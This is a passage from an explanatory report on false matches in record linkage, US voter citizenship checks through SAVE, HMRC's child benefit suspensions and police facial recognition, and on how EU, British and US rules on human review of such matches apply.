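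Twins who live together have the same surname, date of birth and postcode. They score 31.8, more than the man who moved, so the software merges their records. The error arises because the method adds up the scores for each field as if a match on one field were independent of a match on another. That is roughly true among strangers, but twins usually share a surname and often an address as well as a birthday.

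Common names cause another problem, because u is an average over all names. Suppose 4,000 people have the same first name and surname. They form 4,000 × 3,999 / 2 pairs, or about 8 million. If their dates of birth are spread evenly over 25,000 days (about 68 years), one pair in 25,000 shares a date of birth, or about 320 pairs. Nearly 600 of the 4,000 people would have the same name and date of birth as someone else in the group. Real births are not spread evenly, so the true number would be higher.

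When two people share a name and date of birth, a clerk who compares only those details has no reason to suspect that the match is wrong. Software can reduce the problem by using a higher u (the probability that two different people's records agree on a field) for common names, so that agreement on "John Smith" counts for less than agreement on a rare name. Comparing an extra field, such as a middle name, also helps.

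### Citizenship checks of US voters

Several US states have checked their voter rolls with SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system that Congress created in 1986 to verify the immigration status of people applying for benefits. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, explains how DHS changed SAVE in 2025. Before the change, officials looked up one person at a time, generally with a number issued by DHS. They can now submit lists of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, which DHS sends to the Social Security Administration.

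That agency compares each of the three fields with its own record and returns "true" or "false" for each, without adding up points as Fellegi and Sunter did. It also reports whether its record lists the person as a citizen. That report can be wrong even when all three fields match correctly, because many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens and the agency does not require them to update their status afterwards. One voter in the case tried to update their status and failed.

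Both agencies knew about this weakness. DHS warned of "incomplete or false results", and the Social Security Administration cautioned that its citizenship data might not be current. If the Social Security record lists someone as a noncitizen, DHS checks other databases. But ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE needed the person's DHS number to search some of DHS's most accurate citizenship records, and staff cannot always find that number.

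By September 2025, Texas had run more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. Missouri checked about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to suspect. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from counties in both states.

| County | Voters first flagged | Later cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
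| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |

The Missouri figures come from a second list that the state issued after DHS had added passport data. The Texas figures are minimums because they count only people who sent in proof of citizenship or had already shown it to another state office. In Denton County, officials got a clear answer for only 26 of the 84. Twelve were citizens, and the other 14 had said on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers registered them anyway. SAVE therefore does find people who should not be on the roll. Polk County, Florida, confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens, according to PolitiFact.

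NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reports that by April 2026, officials had checked more than 60 million voter records and SAVE had flagged 21,000 people, or about 0.035% of the records. A county clerk cannot tell from that low share how many of the flagged people are citizens. The accuracy rate that DHS gives Congress, which fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, does not help either, because it measures how often agency staff verify records correctly in manual reviews. It could stay at 98% even if most of the flags in a particular county were wrong. For the same reason, the drop does not support the conclusion in The Washington Times (2026) that thousands more citizens were wrongly flagged.

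#### Why officials missed the errors

County officials received names and a label, with no indication that the citizenship data might be years old. The Texas secretary of state's office passed the lists on without checking them, saying it is not an investigative agency. Other files held evidence that would have exposed many of the mistakes. The state's driver's licence office, for example, had proof of citizenship for 11 of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County, but the secretary of state did not ask for it or tell counties to. In Boone County, the clerk, Brianna Lennon, found an error because a flagged man's registration form had the initials of one of her staff, who had registered him at his citizenship ceremony.

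Officials could also omit the word "potential" when describing the results. In December 2025, a senior Justice Department official announced that checks had found "several thousand noncitizens" registered to vote. The department declined to tell NPR whether these were confirmed cases.

Flagged voters had to disprove the result themselves. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager through his parents, did not reply in time to a letter asking for proof, and Texas removed him from the roll. He got back on the roll after renewing his passport and showing it to county officials. Before anyone had checked the results, Missouri told counties to stop flagged voters from voting. When reporters asked the secretary of state whether that was a problem, he called it a "good point". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some states give people only a month to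 prove their eligibility and others suspend them immediately.

States decide what to do when SAVE cannot verify someone's citizenship, as Brian Broderick, who leads the DHS division that runs the system, points out. Texas left the checking to its counties, and some of them just wrote to the voter. This arrangement let each office treat the check as another office's job.

#### What changed

DHS corrected results for at least five states, and Missouri restored the voters whom the new data cleared. A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded system was unlawful. The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, but on 25 September the Supreme Court put it on hold in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting, so states can keep using SAVE during the appeal. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead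 of midterms* that the majority thought the government would probably win. The majority also noted that federal law bars mass removals from the rolls in the 90 days before an election.

In October, the Justice Department also sent California its own list of about 20,000 "likely" noncitizens and asked counties to set their ballots aside. KPBS's *Why San Diego County refused to give private voter information* (2026) reports that two data scientists could not find 8,880 of the 20,930 names, or 42%, on the current voter roll. They had only names and birth dates to compare, so some of the 8,880 may be voters whose names are spelled differently in the two files. One county's list gave birth dates as late as 2044, according to Joffe-Block's *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (2026). The Justice Department called the scientists' analysis "political grandstanding".

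DHS staff did review another set of lists, which the department used to send agents to people's homes. But they had at most 12 minutes to clear each person, according to the judge's findings, as reported in The New Republic's *Judge Orders Trump to End Election Probe Based on Error-Filled Data*. That left little time to find a citizenship certificate in another agency's files. The judge ordered an end to these visits in nine states but gave the government time to appeal.

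The courts rejected the Justice Department's demands in California, and the department dropped the lawsuit after the November election. Just before the election, another judge stopped federal officials from sending states lists of suspected noncitizens. Matthews (2026) notes in *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists* that DHS may still answer individual SAVE requests.

### Child benefit and missing return journeys

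In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, wrongly treated missing travel records as evidence that families had emigrated. HMRC pays child benefit to parents who live in the UK, and payments can usually continue during absences of up to eight weeks. It compared claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who had left and apparently not come back, then suspended payments to about 23,500 claimants.

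Many parents had come home by a route that left no record. Families from Northern Ireland, for example, had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin. The UK and Ireland share a common travel area with no routine immigration checks at the land border, so the records showed their departure but not their return. Other parents had booked a flight but never taken it.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the passport gate. Suppose a million families go on holiday and the records miss 1% of their returns. The software wrongly flags 10,000 families as having emigrated. If another 2,000 families did emigrate in the same period and are also flagged, five out of six flagged families have in fact returned home.

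HMRC staff could not see the error in the travel data, because a family that returned through Dublin looked the same as one that had moved to Spain. HMRC's own payroll tax records would have shown that many of these parents were still working in the UK. HMRC had checked those records in an earlier pilot but dropped the check when it expanded the scheme.

The parents had to prove they still lived in the UK, using documents such as bank statements or letters from schools, while HMRC withheld the money. HMRC apologised to those whose payments it had wrongly suspended, but at first said it was confident that most of the suspensions were correct. Later official figures indicated that more than half of the claimants had still been entitled to the money.

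HMRC then brought back the payroll check and gave parents a month to reply before it stopped their payments. The payroll check should prevent many of the mistakes, though it cannot help parents who have no job. Parents who reply in time keep the money while HMRC looks into the claim, but the extra month does not make the travel records more accurate.

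## What the law requires of human reviewers

In every wrongful arrest described above, a person decided to act on a false match. A law that only forbids software from deciding alone would not have prevented those arrests. Some newer rules go further and specify who must check a match, how many people must agree, or what other evidence the police need.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, such as a police force, which uses it.

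The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, says the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The Act also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

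As a deployer, a police force must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act sets no test for competence and no maximum error rate, so a force could argue that a reviewer who has taken a short course is competent. The Sydney passport officers had taken such a course and did no better than students.

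Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Carragher and Hancock's participants followed many of the computer's wrong answers even after being told to correct them. Article 14 could do more if regulators focus on its requirement for effective oversight, because providers would then have to show that people using their products catch false matches. The article does not specify how they should show this.

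### Which matches the EU rules cover

The strictest oversight rule applies only to "remote biometric identification". This means identifying people without their active involvement by searching a reference database for matches to their faces, fingerprints or other biometric data. The table includes some examples from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not final.

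| Use | Remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| Searching a database for a burglary suspect seen on CCTV | Yes |
| Searching a database for a fingerprint left at a crime scene | Yes |
| Comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport | No |
| Making the same passport check and also searching a criminal database | Yes |
| Searching a database with a photograph just taken in police custody | No |
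| Checking visitors against a terrorism watchlist as they face a scanner to enter a fenced event | No |

The last two are one-to-many searches, so they can return look-alikes, as a CCTV search can. The Commission leaves them out because the person takes an active part in the check. Taking part may improve the photograph, and someone who is present can dispute the result at once, but neither changes how closely a stranger in the gallery resembles that person.

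Record matching can come under the general oversight rule, since the Act's high-risk list includes some systems used to decide who gets public benefits. However, a provider can claim an exemption for software that only does preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's examples include searching and linking files. The European Commission would not exempt software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. A program that flags a parent as having emigrated should therefore count as high-risk, while one that only links the parent's files might not.

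That distinction is risky, because a wrong link can determine the outcome of a case before an official opens the file. The official would see what looked like one person's history, with no sign that some of it belonged to somebody else. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system, and the authorities can overrule them. Software that profiles people, for example by predicting their behaviour, cannot qualify.

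### Two people must agree

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it. But police and border agencies are the main public bodies that make such searches, so if many countries use the exception, the rule will seldom apply to searches that can lead to an arrest.

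Where the rule does apply, its value depends on how independently the two people work. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The text does not expressly prevent the second person from knowing the first one's answer. In the Mayfield case, verifiers who knew the first examiner's conclusion repeated the mistake.

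In the earlier example of 1,000 matches, of which only 100 are correct, a single reviewer accepted 72 right names and 225 wrong ones, so 76% of the accepted names were wrong. If a second reviewer checked those names and made mistakes at the same rates, but unrelated to the first reviewer's, about 52 right names and 56 wrong ones would remain, and 52% would be wrong. If the second reviewer always followed the first, the figure would stay at 76%.

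Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere in between, since a close look-alike can mislead both. The second check would also discard 20 more correct names.

### When EU police need permission to search

Article 26(10) covers searches made after the event. Police who use remote identification for the "targeted search" of a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can make the request up to 48 hours after they start. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use.

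The rule requires no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this exemption applies when police want to find out who someone is, but not when they already have a suspect and want to know where that person went.

Under this reading, police could search a custody gallery for the man from the bus without authorisation. Once they had his name, they would need authorisation to trace him through the cameras at nearby stations. A false match arises in the first search, so a judge may see the case only after a reviewer has accepted the wrong man. The judge would then have to decide whether the next search was strictly necessary, not whether the first match was right, though a careful judge might still ask why police suspect him.

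Article 26(10) also bars police from making any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of such a system. According to the Commission, this is in addition to the oversight duty in Article 14. Further analysis could include checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which could have prevented Alvi Choudhury's arrest.

However, this check appears in the draft guidelines only as an example, and the word "solely" leaves the same gap as the Jacksonville Beach policy. A police force that follows the match with a line-up can say that it did not rely on the software alone. The Commission could close the gap by stating in its final guidelines that evidence derived from the match does not count as additional evidence.

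Police must also record every such search in the case file and send annual reports to the regulators. Member states may pass stricter laws.

### Why the new duties do not yet apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that amendments adopted that summer moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that sets out the duties of providers and deployers, which includes Articles 14 and 26.

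Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market before the new date. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A police force could therefore use its current software for years before the oversight rules apply to it.

### What already binds European police

Until then, the main EU rule on automated police decisions is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law that member states had to write into national law by May 2018. The article forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and either have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country may authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, at least the right to have a person intervene.

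A ban on solely automated decisions prevents an arrest that no officer has considered, but none of the known wrongful arrests happened that way. The ban also leaves open how much an officer must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the legal safeguards because the bank made the formal decision, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

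SCHUFA's argument resembles the Home Office's claim that facial recognition is "not automated decision making" because officers decide what to do with a match. But the ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not cover police processing. The directive for police uses similar wording, so a lawyer could ask a court to read it the same way, but the SCHUFA judgment does not decide that question.

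The ruling matters more directly for EU benefit offices, whose work generally falls under the GDPR. If staff nearly always stop a payment when software flags a claimant, the flag itself may count as the decision. The claimant could then ask for a person to reconsider the case. This would help only if that person looked at new evidence, because a second official working from the same faulty record would be no more likely to notice the mistake.

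### British law and the human check

Britain has no law specifically about police facial recognition. A Home Office guide lists the general laws that apply instead, including the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. It also lists national guidance from the College of Policing, but only for live cameras.

The most important judgment on human review is *Bridges* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition cameras. One of his arguments concerned the equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions could discriminate. The police pointed out that an officer always examined a match before anyone acted on it.

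The Court of Appeal did not accept this as an answer. It noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others. The duty also concerned what the police did to find out about the software, and they had never satisfied themselves that it was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. A force cannot meet the duty just by relying on its reviewers to catch biased results.

*Bridges* gives police a legal reason to commission tests like the National Physical Laboratory's. But the equality duty governs how a public body reaches a decision and does not guarantee a fair outcome. Police chiefs had the laboratory's results when they lowered the threshold for the national search in 2024. No court appears to have decided whether they gave those results enough weight.

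#### Meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on automated decisions, including those for police. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Clicking "accept" without looking at the faces should not count as meaningful involvement. If a solely automated decision has serious effects, the person affected is normally entitled to learn of it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as a face template.

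The Act doesn't say how long a reviewer must look or what information they need, but ministers can make regulations that describe what counts as meaningful involvement. A reviewer who spends ten minutes comparing two faces is surely meaningfully involved but can still accept a look-alike. Likewise, even a careful HMRC official matching records could not have seen the missing return journeys.

#### The 2026 ruling on live cameras

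On 21 April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Cameras near London Bridge had misidentified one of the claimants, the community worker Shaun Thompson, as his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026) record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

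The officers noticed that he might be the wrong man, so in one sense the human check had worked. A false match can therefore affect someone even when the reviewer has doubts about it.

The policy at issue was adopted after Thompson's stop. It allows cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in certain security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Officers must consider whether poor light or other factors could have caused an alert, and must not automatically stop someone because of it. However, the "general expectation" is that officers will speak to the person after their check. An alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, so officers should make further enquiries.

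The claimants argued that the policy gave individual officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy set clear limits on both, unlike the policy criticised in *Bridges*. The claimants did not bring a claim under the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate. Thompson had already settled his claim about the stop itself for an undisclosed sum.

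Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the case concerned the contents of the policy, not how officers apply it. The ruling therefore establishes that the written limits are clear enough to be lawful, but it contains no evidence on how often officers reject a false alert. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown out* that the claimants planned to appeal.

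#### The promised law

The government has announced a plan for a law on police use of facial recognition and other biometrics, but Parliament has not yet passed one. According to Biometric Update, the police inspectorate recommended in late 2026 that the Home Office consider new legislation and introduce a requirement for a statutory code of practice on retrospective searches by the end of June 2027. It also wants independent oversight of every form of police facial recognition.

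A statutory code could make it a legal duty for police to corroborate a match, which only guidance now requires. The code would add little to what British police already do if it counted a second comparison of the same faces as corroboration.

### The Detroit settlement

Some of the most specific rules on what must happen after a match apply to a single American police department, Detroit's. They come from the June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest there. The federal court kept the power to enforce the settlement for four years.

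Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a face search together with the line-up that follows from it. Eurasia Review reports that detectives must also document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review the case.

Detectives also may not put someone in a line-up just because a search returned that person's name. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Otherwise, a witness might be shown an innocent look-alike and become sincerely convinced that he was the person they saw. The limit on arrests alone would not prevent this mistake, which could influence the rest of the investigation.

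Officers must also have training in the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour. Finally, the department agreed to audit its cases since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could find people arrested in the same way as Williams, whereas the other clauses protect only future suspects.

These clauses limit what can happen after a reviewer makes a mistake. They don't make reviewers better at comparing faces, which may be harder for a police department to achieve.

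The settlement's weak point is the meaning of "independent and reliable". A detective might cite as evidence that a suspect lives near the shop, although thousands of people do. Eurasia Review proposes a useful test, which is to ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect the person to the crime if the name suggested by the software were removed from the file. Investigators would have to apply the test to everything that followed from the name, including a witness's choice from a line-up.

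### State laws in the United States

Several states have passed laws on police facial recognition, and their requirements differ widely. The table gives examples and is not a complete list.

| Requirement | States | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Washington | A match alone cannot establish probable cause |
| Independent corroboration | Maryland | Police need additional evidence that they obtained independently |
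| Trained review | Colorado, Washington | A trained person with authority to change the outcome must review decisions with legal effects |
| Court approval | Massachusetts, Montana | Police need a court order or warrant for many searches |
| Disclosure | Colorado, Maryland, Washington | The authorities must tell defendants about the use of facial recognition |

The strength of a corroboration rule can depend on a few words. In Washington, police can combine a match with other lawfully obtained evidence, and an officer might count a line-up as such evidence. Maryland requires independently obtained evidence, which makes it harder to argue that a line-up counts. Its law took effect in October 2024, more than three years after police arrested Kimberlee Williams based on a match in a Maryland case.

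The laws that require trained reviewers resemble Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They should stop police from assigning reviews to people who haven't learned how the software works, but a trained reviewer can still accept a false match.

Court approval protects privacy more than accuracy. When police ask for permission to search, no candidate list exists yet, so the judge cannot know whether the result will be wrong. Disclosure to the defendant comes after charges, by which time an innocent person may already have spent months in jail. Disclosure can still shorten a case, because a defence lawyer who knows about the search can ask how police found the suspect.

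Virginia tried another approach in a 2022 law that kept face matches out of applications for arrest and search warrants. This prevents a judge from giving a match too much weight. But if the application relies on a witness instead, the judge may not learn that the software had first identified the person the witness picked.

Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on how police must review or corroborate face matches. A federal agency can write rules for its own staff, but they would not bind a county sheriff. In a state without such a law, police mostly follow their own department's policy, subject to the ordinary constitutional limits on arrest.

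### Whether the rules would have stopped a false match

Suppose a face search returns a man who closely resembles the attacker from the bus, two trained reviewers accept the match, and a witness picks him from a line-up. Suppose also that each rule in the table applies and that police follow it.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the arrest? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, two-person check | No, because both reviewers accepted the match |
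| AI Act, no decision based solely on a match | Probably not, if the line-up counts as further evidence |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No, because people took part in the decision |
| *Bridges* and the equality duty | Not directly, though testing might have led to better software |
| Data (Use and Access) Act | No, if the reviewers made a real comparison |
| Metropolitan Police policy on live alerts | Uncertain, because it leaves the further enquiries to officers |
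| Detroit settlement | Yes, unless police had independent evidence against him |
| Maryland's law | Probably, because the line-up followed from the match |
| Laws against a match as the sole basis for arrest | Probably not, if the line-up counts |
| Laws on court approval or disclosure | No, because they apply before the match or after the arrest |

The two-person example shows why the last check matters most. After checks by two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated, about 52 right names and 56 wrong ones remained. If witnesses then pick 60% of the guilty suspects and 40% of the innocent look-alikes, as in the earlier line-up example, about 31 right names and 22 wrong ones remain. This means 42% of the names are still wrong after three people have agreed on each one.

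Now suppose police look for a payment or phone record that places each suspect at the scene, and find one for half of the guilty people and 1% of the innocent ones. About 16 right names and an expected 0.2 wrong ones would remain, so about 1% of the remaining names would be wrong. These figures are invented, but the improvement comes from using evidence that doesn't depend on how the suspects look.

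On the same figures, police following such a rule could not yet arrest 15 of the 31 guilty people. Prosecutors who object to strict corroboration rules have a point, particularly when a suspect is dangerous and other evidence takes time to find. But police can continue to investigate someone they have not arrested.

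## What inspections found and how review could be improved

Guidance in Britain already tells police to find independent evidence before they act on a face match. In 2026, inspectors and the data protection regulator checked how forces use face searches. Some investigators did not know the rule, and most forces kept too little information to show whether their checks worked.

### The police inspectorate's report

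In November 2025, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches. HMICFRS published its findings a year later in *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*. The inspection did not examine live cameras or the phone apps that officers use in the street.

Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers' heavy reliance on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action".

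Less experienced investigators were the most likely to misunderstand a match and were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update. Most of the training and guidance is for the operators who run the searches, yet the investigator is the one who can check a payment record or ask the suspect's employer where he was.

The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, so it may still have done so. They would need the original image, the threshold at the time and the candidate list to judge a single case, and many forces keep poor records. Even with complete records, they could rarely say whether the same search would have gone differently for a white suspect. Too few wrongful arrests are known for them to compare groups instead.

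Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but could still search. These photographs add look-alikes to the gallery, and deleting them would have prevented any false matches to them.

Forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, but an earlier report from the same inspectorate, HMICFRS, had told them to search more. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes that advice, which the National Police Chiefs' Council welcomed. HMICFRS still considers the searches valuable when police use them properly. It may be right, because a force that doesn't record results can't show its successes.

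### The user survey and the audit returns

The Home Office published its survey of 779 users of the Police National Database alongside the inspection. A third of respondents were wrong or unsure about the status of a match, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Some may have had training and forgotten it, which would also be a concern.

Police forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their face searches. LBC gives the results for England and Wales:

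| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figure of two forces understates compliance, because another ten did more than the rule requires. The rows add up to 43, the number of forces in England and Wales, so apparently 12 forces met the requirement and 31 either did not or could not show that they had.

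Big Brother Watch concludes from the inspection that people could become suspects with no record of why. That is fair where a force does not log its searches, but practice varies a great deal. The inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal, a program that manages and analyses the force's face searches.

### What the inspectors recommended

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. The table lists the main ones, as Biometric Update reports them.

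| Deadline | Who | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Home Office | Consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice |
| 30 June 2027 | College of Policing | Review training for database users and add guidance to the national training of investigators |
| 30 June 2027 | National Police Chiefs' Council | Set rules on what forces tell the public |
| Mid-2027 | All forces | Adopt a policy on retrospective searches |
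| End of 2027 | National Police Chiefs' Council | Set out what information forces must keep about their searches |
| End of 2027 | Government | Create independent oversight of all police facial recognition |
| End of 2027 | Home Office | Launch the new national system, with mandatory training |

Inspectors also want officials to review the audit rules and carry out more data protection impact assessments by June 2027. These assessments are written analyses of a system's risks to people's privacy.

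Training investigators should help, because it is much easier to learn that a match is only a lead than to learn to tell two similar strangers apart. But the requirement for a code is due six months before the rules on what data to collect, so the people drafting the code may not know how often matches are wrong. None of the recommendations that HMICFRS and Biometric Update describe would directly measure how often reviewers accept a look-alike as a match.

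The government had announced its own plans on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. Biometric Update reports that the watchdog could pause deployments, and that police would have to show independent test results proving the technology does not discriminate by age, sex or race. If those tests cover only the software, as the National Physical Laboratory's did, they will not show whether reviewers correct the software's mistakes or add to them.

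### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO, the data protection regulator, completed five audits of police facial recognition between 2025 and 2026. The forces took part voluntarily. For the two most recent audits, the auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations.

The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented lawful basis and used no more data than they needed for live cameras, but that compliance varied and significant improvements were still necessary. Forces complied better with the rules for live cameras than with those for retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update. That may be because live cameras have attracted more public attention and have their own national guidance.

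The auditors rated West Yorkshire's controls on retrospective searches "reasonable" and Greater Manchester's only "limited". Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. The ICO made 107 recommendations across the five audits, including keeping full logs, setting standards for image quality and checking accuracy regularly. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part.

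The ratings concern compliance with data protection law. A force with a good policy and complete logs can still have reviewers who accept one look-alike in five as a match, though its logs would make the problem easier to find.

Essex Police had reported only one false match in 383,000 scans by its live facial recognition cameras. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that the force later paused the cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The low count does not rule out either problem, because one error is too few to compare groups and a count of false matches excludes wanted people the cameras missed. The ICO scheduled a further audit, of the Metropolitan Police, for later in 2026.

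### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

The case for better training and fuller records rests on the assumption that human review is basically a sound safeguard. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems.

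Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, overrule good advice and cannot reliably tell the two apart, so a rule that depends on their judgment gives little protection. Such a rule can also do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

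Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could start. He does not conclude that officials should let software decide alone.

British policing offers some support for his argument. Police chiefs restored a threshold that they knew produced more biased results, and the Home Office's main defence was that people check every match. We can't know whether the chiefs would have kept the higher threshold without reviewers to point to. The defence assumed that reviewers catch these errors, but neither body appears to have published figures on how many they catch.

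#### Replies to Green

Human review does remove errors. In the Maryland experiment, volunteers rejected three-quarters of the pairs of faces that belonged to different people, even when the pairs were labelled as matches. A department that abolished review because reviewers make mistakes would lose that benefit.

These figures are evidence against the claim that review is useless, but they are compatible with Green's objection to policies that assume a benefit nobody has measured. The Maryland volunteers were not police staff looking at CCTV, so a police force still needs to test its own reviewers.

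In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied government staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A fault made their software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

These workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had information they could use to question the score. A face reviewer usually has no such information, and one who sees only two photographs is working from the same evidence the software used. The study therefore supports the investigator's check more than the reviewer's.

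Green's alternative also has a weakness, because an agency can approve a system with good evidence and later ignore new evidence. The National Physical Laboratory's test was the sort of evidence Green wants, and police chiefs had read its findings when they lowered the threshold again. A watchdog that can pause a system would make such evidence harder to ignore, if it uses that power.

Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Those who rely on review as a safeguard should be able to say how many false matches it stops. Several changes to the reviewer's work could help stop more of them, and some would also measure how many are stopped.

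### Comparing before seeing the score or rank

In sequential unmasking, a procedure from forensic science, examiners receive information in stages and record a judgement before they see anything that might sway it. Reviewers in a face search would first see only the probe image and note its visible features, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, and any parts too blurred to use. The system would then show the candidates in random order, withholding their criminal records, and reveal their scores only after the reviewer had recorded a decision. The reviewer would still need the date of each photograph to allow for ageing.

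Recording the probe's features before looking at a candidate's makes it harder to read the candidate's features into unclear marks. The FBI has required its fingerprint examiners to do this since the Mayfield case. Shuffling the candidates addresses the extra attention that fingerprint examiners gave to whichever print was at the top of the list.

Even when the scores are hidden, reviewers still know that the software chose these faces. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards "match" even in the ratings they gave before each verdict appeared, possibly because they had learned from earlier verdicts what to expect. A reviewer who sees the software's answer after every search could develop the same leaning, so it may be better never to reveal it.

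One objection to shuffling the candidate list is that ranking saves time. When the right person is in the gallery and the image is good, the software nearly always ranks him first. In a shuffled list of 50, the reviewer would find him after about 25 comparisons on average.

Shuffling the candidates adds little work. Suppose reviewers spend a minute on each candidate and stop when they find the right person, which happens in 2% of 25,000 searches a month. In the other 24,500 searches, they must reject all 50 candidates in any order, which takes about 20,400 hours. Shuffling adds about 200 hours to the remaining 500 searches, or 1%. If it slowed a real department down by much more than this, its reviewers had probably not been checking the bottom of the list properly.

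### Two reviewers who do not know each other's answer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained reviewers accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. If two such reviewers worked separately and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept one of these matches 4.4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21).

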